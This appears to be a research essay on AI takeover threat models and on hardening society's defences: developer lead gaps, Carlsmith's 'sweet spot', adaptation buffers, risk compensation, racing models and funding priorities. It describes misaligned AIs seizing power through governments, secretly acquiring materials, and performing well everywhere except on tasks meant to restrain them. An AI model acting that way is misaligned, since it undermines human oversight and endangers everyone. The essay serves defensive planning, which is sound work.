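Buterin's plan needs at least two independent developers, a small gap between them, and an aligned AI at a company that isn't far behind. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for the defenders to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another during a takeoff. But he expects a company that does the extra work needed for alignment to fall more than three months behind.

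The leaders are currently close. Epoch AI gave these scores on its capabilities index to models released by mid-June 2026. It also found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gaps can be converted roughly into months.

| Developer | Best score | Approximate time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 1 week |
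| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7 months |
| xAI | 148.9 | 11 months |

These gaps are uncertain because the range around each leading score is more than ten points wide. Converting them to months is also imprecise. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best openly released models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points. At 14 points a year, that gap would be a lag of seven months, but the measured lag was four.

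Other comparisons also show close competition. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that in March 2026 people would prefer the top-ranked company's answer to the fourth-ranked company's only about 53 percent of the time. The gap between countries is larger, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

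These figures describe released models, so they could miss a large lead inside a company. The same gap in time would also matter much more in a fast takeoff. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that, between rival countries, the difference in capability matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. The table below shows how many times as capable as a trailing AI the leading AI would be if capability doubles at a steady rate.

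| Lead | If capability doubles every four months | If it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 90 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8,000 times |

Davidson thinks a six-month lead needn't be decisive, because even a superintelligence may need years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover. That is more plausible at the slower rate than at the faster one, where the leader might find a quicker way to take over that the second-strongest AI wouldn't recognize.

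The race between AI companies could also stop being close before defenders need a rival AI. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business with better products. Governments could try to prevent this by blocking mergers and buying from several developers. But competition pressures developers to spend less time on alignment, and a second AI that is just as misaligned may join the first.

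## Can earlier AI build defenses, and can society adopt them, in time?

A defending AI as strong as the attacker may also be misaligned, or may arrive too late. Before superintelligence exists, people could instead use weaker AIs that cannot yet take over to repair software, design cheaper filters and watch for intruders. This plan works only if the period before superintelligence lasts long enough for people to install what these AIs produce.

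### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range in which AIs can already help greatly with safety but can't yet take over. He explains its importance with two feedback loops. In the first, AIs speed up AI research, which produces more capable AIs that speed it up further. In the second, AIs that are still safe to use strengthen people's protections, and better protections let people safely use somewhat more capable AIs. The second loop has to outpace the first or slow it down. The protections include formally verified code, tools that detect manipulation, and cheap, rapid tests for disease. Carlsmith also suggests that ordinary AIs competing in the economy would leave fewer easy profits for a rogue one, though he doubts this is the best use of safety work.

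Above this range, people depend on AIs choosing not to take over. Carlsmith expects people will eventually have to rely on AIs' motives to some extent, so he sees the sweet spot as a time to prepare for that.

### Three ways to miss it

There may be no stage at which AI can transform the world's defenses but can't yet defeat them. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders believed in early 2024 that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt to align AI. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a long pause in AI development. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it.

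He adds that different kinds of work may have different sweet spots. One already seems to exist for finding software flaws. In 2026, AI models that almost certainly couldn't have taken over the world found more than 100,000 flaws for selected companies. But this doesn't show that an AI could secure software against a superintelligence while remaining too weak to be dangerous.

The period when AI can design defenses but is not yet superintelligent may also be too short for society to adopt them. Even if Agent-4 in AI 2027 had been trustworthy and had designed a perfect respirator on its first day, factories would have had only three months to produce it before superintelligence arrived.

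Finally, developers may be unable to get useful work out of the AIs. People might not be able to tell good safety work from bad, and a misaligned AI might do well on everything except the tasks that would restrain it. Some defensive work would also give an AI new opportunities to do harm, such as access to a power grid it is supposed to protect.

### Making the range wider

If AIs in the sweet spot keep improving the world's defenses, the takeover threshold, which is the upper limit of the range, can keep moving away from them. Suppose the threshold is twice the AIs' present capability. Capability doubles every T months, and defensive work doubles the threshold every U months. If U is greater than T, the AIs reach the threshold after

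t = 1 / (1/T − 1/U) months.

| Capability doubles every | Threshold stays fixed | Threshold doubles every 8 months | Threshold doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 24 months | never |
| 8 months | 8 months | never | never |

Slowing AI progress and hardening society faster therefore achieve much more together than separately. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months. Slowing that to every eight months would stretch the range to eight months, and so would doubling the threshold every eight months. If people do both, the AIs never reach the threshold.

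No real defense can keep doubling forever, and a defense raises the threshold for an attack only once people have installed it. The threshold for an open attack may also rise while the threshold for winning over a government stays the same. A reader of *AI for AI safety* points out that safety depends on many things besides capability, including whether a company does everything right.

### When to slow down

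Carlsmith's case for slowing down in the sweet spot rather than before it is strongest if people can hold back AI development for only a limited time. Suppose governments can agree on only one six-month pause, and AIs in the sweet spot speed up defensive research fivefold. A pause then would produce as much research as thirty months of work without AI, while an earlier pause would produce only six months' worth.

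Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument decisive. An early pause might make a later one easier, because governments would have practiced cooperating and built ways to check on one another. He also thinks people are right to distrust developers who race toward a danger and promise to stop at the last moment. AIs in the sweet spot may be harmless only because of the countermeasures, and they could quickly produce stronger AIs if someone assigned them to. Developers may not know when they have entered the sweet spot.

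The best time to slow AI development also depends on how people want to use the time gained. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions better security at biological laboratories as one precaution that a slowdown could allow, along with better alignment. AI could greatly speed up alignment research, but it would do less for a laboratory that needs new locks, guards and inspections. Six months gained early would help that laboratory nearly as much as six months gained later, so people have little reason to wait for better AI before starting such work.

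### Choosing which tools come first

Defensive uses of AI don't have to appear in whatever order the market produces them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, propose speeding up three groups of tools:

- **Understanding.** Forecasting and fact-checking systems could help people see a danger coming and agree on what is true.
- **Cooperation.** AI negotiators could search for agreements that human delegations would miss, and AI inspectors could check compliance without revealing secrets.
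- **Particular risks.** AIs could automate alignment research, protect companies' models from theft, and look for new pathogens.

Developers can speed the development of such a tool by collecting training examples or writing tests that measure how well it works. AI companies can reserve computing power for it. Others can build a usable product around it and prepare institutions to adopt it, so that people can use it as soon as the underlying AI is good enough. Anyone can start this work without the broad agreement that slowing a dangerous technology often requires.

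Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect to speed up tools that companies already want to sell by only weeks or months, but less profitable ones by perhaps years. A few months could still matter if they reverse the order in which two capabilities appear. If AI can design a new kind of attack in month 10 and the matching defense in month 12, attackers have a two-month head start. Speeding up the defense by three months gives defenders a one-month lead. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want about 30 percent of the people who work on existential risk to focus on speeding up such tools now. They also warn that some tools for cooperation could help a small group seize power.

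Yudkowsky doubts that defensive AI will arrive before the harm. In the replies to Kokotajlo's post about Buterin, he asks why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. He adds that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous or invest massively in fast defenses. The lack of an AI to counter delusions is partly a failure of foresight, since the delusions surprised most observers. Governments' inaction after Covid is harder to excuse, because everyone knew by then what a pandemic could do.

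### Adaptation buffers

Most AI policy tries to influence which systems companies build and who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that this approach becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it obstructs beneficial uses too. They recommend also preparing society so that a given AI capability does less harm even if it spreads just as widely.

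The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time people have to prepare for a dangerous AI capability an "adaptation buffer". It begins when they can clearly foresee the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. The first model able to help a novice attack a power grid, for example, may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. An ability that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming computer only a couple of years later.

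She compares permanent restrictions to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She prefers to lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability somewhat or by forecasting it earlier. In that time, software companies could build the newest models into defensive products before attackers get them, governments could help infrastructure operators prepare, and officials could plan how to recover from a major attack.

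A new AI capability may spread soon after it first exists. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best AI. If people foresee a capability twelve months before it exists, and it takes four more months to spread, they have sixteen months to prepare. Foreseeing it a year earlier would give them more extra time than doubling the four months it takes to spread.

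A rogue AI would shorten the buffer further, because it might be the most capable model and wouldn't have to wait for the capability to spread. People would then have only the twelve months of warning. Toner says her argument concerns misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would protect against a takeover. Even for misuse, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

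### From discovery to daily use

Before a defense protects anyone, somebody has to discover it, manufacturers or programmers have to build it, regulators may have to approve it, customers have to buy it, and people have to put it to use. AI can speed up the thinking at any of these steps, but most of the thinking happens early. Suppose a new defense takes 36 months, of which 12 are spent designing, calculating and writing. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the defense still takes about 25 months.

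| Step | Months without AI | Months of thinking | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 8 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Building | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Approval | 6 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Purchase | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Use | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 12 | 25.2 |

The tenfold speed-up shortens the project by less than a third. An AI a hundred times as fast as people would cut the total only to 24.1 months, and even instant thinking would leave 24. By contrast, governments could save four months by buying the product while regulators were still reviewing it, though they would risk paying for something that doesn't work.

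In 2020, governments paid factories to make Covid vaccines before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of one vaccine on January 13, two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized it on December 18, about eleven months later. A superhuman AI designer could have saved at most two days. Much of the remaining time went into trials, including one with about 30,000 volunteers, where researchers had to wait for enough people to catch the disease. Because factories had already made doses, vaccinations began within days of authorization. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

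For software, the last step, installing the repair, often takes the longest. Microsoft released a repair for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, malware called WannaCry spread through that flaw to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. Most of the owners could have installed the repair for free. The early-access programs of 2026 left a similar backlog, because AI found flaws much faster than developers repaired them.

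A new defensive tool may also need testing where people will use it. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra notes that AI products learn from real-world failures, which take time to collect, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. A utility might reasonably refuse to be the first to let an AI disconnect parts of its grid during an attack.

### How slowly people take up AI

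Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, because developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

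In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He compares AI to electricity in factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half two decades later. Many owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around the motors.

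In a more recent US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI grew from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. At half a percentage point a month, AI would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms, although adoption often speeds up before it levels off. The survey counts any business use, so even fewer firms likely use AI for their own security.

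The ChatGPT case also suggests a way to speed up adoption. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once the next version, GPT-5, began choosing automatically when to use them. Defenses that work by default, such as software that repairs itself or a building code that requires good filters, could spread in the same way.

But somebody has to set those defaults. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience gets too little attention partly because it needs many decision-makers to cooperate. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and hospitals, schools and utilities have to act. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order, so restrictions look more attractive even where they achieve less.

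### Do attackers have to wait too?

Slow adoption matters more if it holds defenders back more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan say an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational change, and they base their argument about misuse on the offense-defense balance and on preparation.

In the table above, an attacker that needed only discovery and building would finish in 18 months without AI and 9 months with it. The defender's time falls from 36 months to 25.2. AI saves the defender more months, but the defender then takes 2.8 times as long as the attacker, up from twice as long. AI speeds up the attacker more because thinking makes up a larger share of its project. But a rogue AI would have other delays, since it would have to obtain materials secretly and couldn't test a weapon openly.

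Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier cases in which defenders caught up with attackers. Internet worms, programs that spread by themselves, did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could once bring down leading websites. Companies then improved their software, and free tools that find flaws faster than any person became a routine part of defense. Those defenders could recover from early losses, but a successful AI takeover might leave nobody able to improve the defenses afterward.

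Slow adoption can also protect people. An AI that means to gain power through a government needs officials to rely on it and generals to connect it to their weapons. If institutions replace their procedures as slowly as air traffic control does, Agent-5's rise would take longer than the two years it has in AI 2027. But officials might adopt a brilliant AI adviser quickly and order air filters slowly, because the adviser helps them immediately and the filters may never seem necessary.

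AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside its own design, such as the need for real-world experience. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That weakens their judgment, although people still lead the research.

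### Could a robot economy install the filters?

Buterin agrees that many of his defenses would be unrealistic to install quickly in today's world, where parts of government still run on pen and paper. But in *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that a world whose AIs can cover fields with factories could install them in its buildings just as fast. He also expects a robot economy to make most of the equipment locally, without global supply chains.

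Labor would not be an obstacle. AI 2027 describes factories that make a million robots a month. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings, so if each robot from one month's production installed filters in one building a day, they would finish in six days, provided they had enough filters.

Getting permission would take longer. A company can build a factory on empty land with the consent of one landowner and one government, but filters have to go into buildings that millions of people own and use. A government could order the work in an emergency, as governments closed schools within days in 2020, but it would first have to believe the danger was real.

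The robots also arrive late in the story, at the end of 2028, and the misaligned AI directs the factories that make them. Kokotajlo has challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicts that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective AI tools. Nobody could build them before 2028, he argues, and by then OpenBrain and its AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. Filters and repaired software meant to protect people during 2028 would therefore have to be in place before the robot economy exists.

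## Where should money and effort go, and could hardening invite more risk?

Governments and donors have to choose between filters, software repairs and alignment research before they know how fast AI will take off. Hardening probably helps most in a slow takeoff, when people have time to install defenses, but an AI takeover is probably more likely in a fast takeoff.

### Comparing two uses of the same money

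One way to weigh these against each other is to consider each takeoff speed separately. Multiply its probability (p) by the risk of takeover at that speed (r) and by the share of that risk that the next unit of spending would remove (s). Then add the results:

reduction in risk = p₁r₁s₁ + p₂r₂s₂ + p₃r₃s₃.

A unit can be any sum, as long as it is the same for both uses. The inputs below are invented.

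| Takeoff | Probability | Takeover risk | Share removed by hardening | Share removed by alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 50% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Slow | 30% | 10% | 15% | 4% |

The total risk before spending is 26 percent. A unit of hardening cuts it by 0.075 percentage points through the fast case, 0.40 through the medium case and 0.45 through the slow case, or about 0.93 in all. A unit of alignment research cuts it by 0.45, 0.32 and 0.12 in the same order, or 0.89 in all. Hardening therefore reduces total risk slightly more, although it does almost nothing in the fast case, which is the most dangerous.

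The ranking changes easily.

| Change to the inputs | Hardening | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fast takeoff 40% likely, slow 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Fast takeoff 20% likely, slow 40% | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Risk in a fast takeoff 80% | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| Risk in a slow takeoff 5% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Hardening removes nothing in a fast takeoff | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Alignment research removes 2% in a fast takeoff | 0.93 | 0.74 |

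Moving just two percentage points of probability from slow to fast takeoff puts alignment research ahead of hardening. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed could shift someone's estimate by more than that. Hardening is also less valuable if people would probably cope with a slow takeoff anyway, because it then has less risk to remove.

Nobody has measured the shares in the last two columns, so the method can't show which use of money is better, but it does help locate disagreements. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would put hardening's share near zero at every speed, in which case no plausible change in the probabilities would make hardening a good investment.

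### Later units, other donors and ordinary disasters

Each further unit of spending usually achieves less than the one before, because people buy the most useful things first. If every unit removes 10 percent less risk than the last, ten units of hardening cut the risk by 6.0 points, while five units of hardening and five of the other use cut it by 7.4. When two uses are this close in effectiveness, splitting the money reduces risk more than spending it all on one.

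For some defenses, though, the last measures added can matter most. Buterin's measures against airborne disease, for example, achieve most when the last of them push an outbreak's reproduction number below 1. A donor who can pay for only half of such a program might do better to spend the money elsewhere.

The value of further hardening also depends on what others have already funded. If another donor paid for five units of hardening, the next unit would be worth 0.55 points instead of 0.93. A neglected field is more likely to have cheap opportunities left, though it may also lack organizations that could use a large grant well.

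If hardening's protection against human attackers and natural pandemics is worth as much as another 0.2 percentage point cut in takeover risk per unit, alignment research catches up with hardening only when the probability of fast takeoff rises to 40 percent and that of slow takeoff falls by the same amount. If a takeover would kill everyone, cutting its risk by 0.2 points prevents 16 million expected deaths, close to the World Health Organization's estimate of 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of Covid. For people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, hardening's other benefits would have to be much larger to be worth 0.2 points.

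### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

These calculations assume that hardening doesn't affect how fast AI takes off. If a unit of hardening encouraged developers to hurry, and so moved one percentage point of probability from slow to fast takeoff, the risk would rise by 0.4 percentage points. That would cancel more than 40 percent of the benefit.

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had canceled the benefits of American car-safety rules. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required equipment, such as seat belts. But Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths in the accident statistics. He concluded that drivers had become less careful, so additional pedestrian deaths offset any lives the equipment saved among car occupants.

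Later research on seat belts mostly contradicts him. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American states as they introduced seat-belt laws in the 1980s and 1990s. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive more carelessly.

Compensation seems stronger when protection helps people do something they already want to do. In a Munich study, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because their drivers took corners harder. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, an American racing series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. AI companies also compete to be fastest, so they may behave more like these drivers than like commuters.

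But a safer car protects the person who decides how fast to drive, whereas respirators for nurses and power workers mostly protect people outside the AI companies. A company that ignored the danger to others wouldn't become more reckless because those people had respirators. Voters and regulators do care about that danger, though, and might let companies develop AI faster if they thought society was well protected.

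### Would protection only make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm even if nobody became careless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, so it only means that she will fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has four premises:

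1. AI will eventually fail badly, in an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't take safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask which premise to give up.

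An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all disasters takes much more precision than causing one. Even if safety kept pace on average, the danger would sometimes get ahead. This is a good argument against expecting perfect safety, but it doesn't show that failure is certain, since AI's capability might level off or governments might stop its development first.

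Hardening mainly challenges the second premise, because filters and masks reduce the harm that an AI of a given power can do. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, unless the measures encourage faster AI development. But they doubt that such measures could prevent a final catastrophe, because undoing damage is much harder than causing it. They compare undoing damage to smoothing out the ripples after someone throws a rock into a pond. That comparison fits a vaccine that arrives after an attack better than a filter that is already running.

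They also worry that reducing harm could make the time of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of an AI's power, an AI that fails at a power of 5 does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely to fail at 2 or 8 does 34 on average. However, they allow that damage might have a maximum. If the first superintelligence would already kill everyone in an undefended world, a stronger one couldn't kill more people.

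The third premise is doubtful because defenses don't always postpone the first failure. They can also make an early attempt fail in public with few deaths, which would warn people.

Defenses that postpone the first failure may still reduce the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when people can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is hit first instead, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They reply that with AI, losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Their argument therefore depends on how likely an early disaster is to prevent a later one.

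Suppose that without hardening, an early AI disaster kills a million people. If the survivors don't respond by giving up dangerous AI, there is then a 10 percent chance of a second disaster that kills all eight billion people. Hardening prevents the early disaster and lowers the chance of the later one to 9 percent. In this case, hardening leads to fewer expected deaths unless the early disaster has more than about a 10 percent chance of making people give up dangerous AI permanently.

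A disaster of that size might well have that effect. After the incidents of 2026, which did limited damage, OpenAI paused some training but planned to resume it. But few governments would defend leaving people unprotected so that their deaths might persuade everyone else, and nobody could know beforehand that doing so would work. People could also stop AI development directly instead of withholding protection. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as policies their argument might support.

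### Racing faster in a safer world

A simple model shows how competition could use up the benefits of hardening. Suppose n companies race to build a superintelligence. Company i works at speed xᵢ, their speeds add up to S, and a company's chance of winning is its share of that total. Each unit of total speed adds h to the chance of a disaster, which would make winning worthless. If the prize is worth 1, the company can expect

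(xᵢ / S) × (1 − hS).

When every company picks its best speed given what the others do, the total is S = (n − 1) / (nh). The chance of disaster is then

hS = (n − 1) / n.

The chance of disaster doesn't depend on h. With two companies, it is 50 percent however safe the technology is. If h is 1 percent, each company works at a speed of 25. If hardening halves h, each company speeds up to 50 and the risk stays the same.

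Real companies can't speed up without limit. If a chip shortage keeps both companies below a speed of 30, halving h lowers the risk from 50 percent to 30 percent. A company that ignores the danger already goes as fast as it can, so hardening gives it no reason to go faster.

The worst case is a defense that people overrate. If the companies believe that hardening has halved h when it has cut it by only a quarter, they still double their speed, and the risk rises to 75 percent. This is a reason to test defenses realistically and publish the results, including the bad ones.

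The number of racers matters as well. With five companies instead of two, the chance of disaster in this model is 80 percent. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that get ahead by skimping on safety. It also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can knowing how far the other teams have got. Hardening could also raise the risk if it made the industry look safer and this attracted more investors and competitors.

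### Have developers cited society's defenses as a reason to release?

Risk compensation would be easy to recognize if a company justified releasing a stronger model by saying that society could now withstand it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic instead justified releasing stronger models by saying that the models' own safeguards would prevent serious misuse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, by saying that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". These include training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring that can stop it if it exceeds its instructions. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company could not make models like Mythos Preview generally available until it had safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer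 yet had. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and described its new safeguards in the announcement as "robust enough for a general release".

These plans still included help for defenders. OpenAI calls helping them find and fix flaws "a central pillar" of its approach to safety. On the day it unveiled Astra, it announced its $1 billion program of subsidized tools, training and support for defenders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Anthropic gave selected organizations about two months with Mythos Preview before it released Fable 5. Willison thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams time to get ahead.

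Outsiders can't easily tell whether either company would have waited longer if defenders had been less prepared. Helping defenders could also prepare them for other developers' models. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### Who pays for hardening now

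The largest private commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, without saying how much would go to each. In March 2026 it pledged to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. OpenAI says this includes early spending from the $25 billion and also covers jobs and community programs, though Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as additional money. Even $1 billion would be a large increase from 2024, when the foundation gave away $7.6 million, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

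The OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants when Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *Resilience in the age of AI*. The essay lists four areas: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the first two are hardening. In biology, the foundation plans to favor defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, it wants to help organizations that can't afford good protection. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem.

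OpenAI's separate $1 billion for cyber defenders is mostly access to its own products, so it may cost the company much less. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that the program starts with American water and electricity companies, local governments, banks and nonprofits. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar program that gives approved developers and government partners access to a biology model.

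Coefficient Giving has supported biosecurity since at least 2017, when it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It recently funded research on protecting indoor spaces.

Governments spend more each year than these donors, mainly to protect against criminals, hostile states and epidemics. In 2024 the US civilian cybersecurity agency had a budget of about $3 billion, and the agency that pays for drugs and vaccines against pandemics and biological attacks had about $1 billion. Spending on society's defenses against AI in particular is much smaller. AISI offered £8.5 million for research on the subject that year.

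### What MIRI, Buterin and Forethought would fund first

MIRI would put its effort into an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In the invented example, a unit of spending with a 5 percent chance of securing a treaty that removed 80 percent of the risk would be worth 1.04 points, more than a unit spent on hardening or alignment research. With a 1 percent chance, it would be worth only 0.21. MIRI's case therefore depends on whether governments can be persuaded, as well as on its low opinion of the alternatives.

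Buterin would pay for the defenses in his d/acc program, such as clean air and secure software. His later date for superhuman AI favors hardening in the calculation. But he also wants to keep several developers close together in the race, which could add risk because, in the race model, more competitors mean more pressure to hurry. Slowing down development, which he supports, would help offset that risk.

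*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, considers an objection to spending early on anything except alignment. The objection is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so other preparations won't matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can.

They agree that some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, can wait because AI may soon do it much faster. If AI can do ten years of that work in one, a year of human effort now saves the AI only about five weeks. They think preparation for nanotechnology can mostly wait too.

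Other problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse count destructive new technologies and AI takeover itself among these. Sometimes the chance to act also disappears early. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, as long as neither knows who will win the race to superintelligence. After the race, the winner has little reason to share.

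By this reasoning, designing a drug against a particular pathogen can often wait for better AI, but making masks and replacing old factory controllers can't, because better AI would speed up that work much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to stockpile protective equipment, install germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and set up monitoring for new pathogens as soon as possible.

The actions they find especially promising are broader and could help with problems nobody has foreseen. They want AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and access to the best models for civil servants. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that very rapid progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The AI tools could help officials notice a danger in time, but they could also get officials used to relying on AI advice, as Agent-5 does.

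One of their proposals for slowing the fastest period of progress is to start it earlier, so that the change spreads over a longer time. In the example above, moving five percentage points of probability from fast to slow takeoff would cut the risk by two points. But an earlier start would leave fewer years to make masks and install filters beforehand, so hardening would remove less of the remaining risk.
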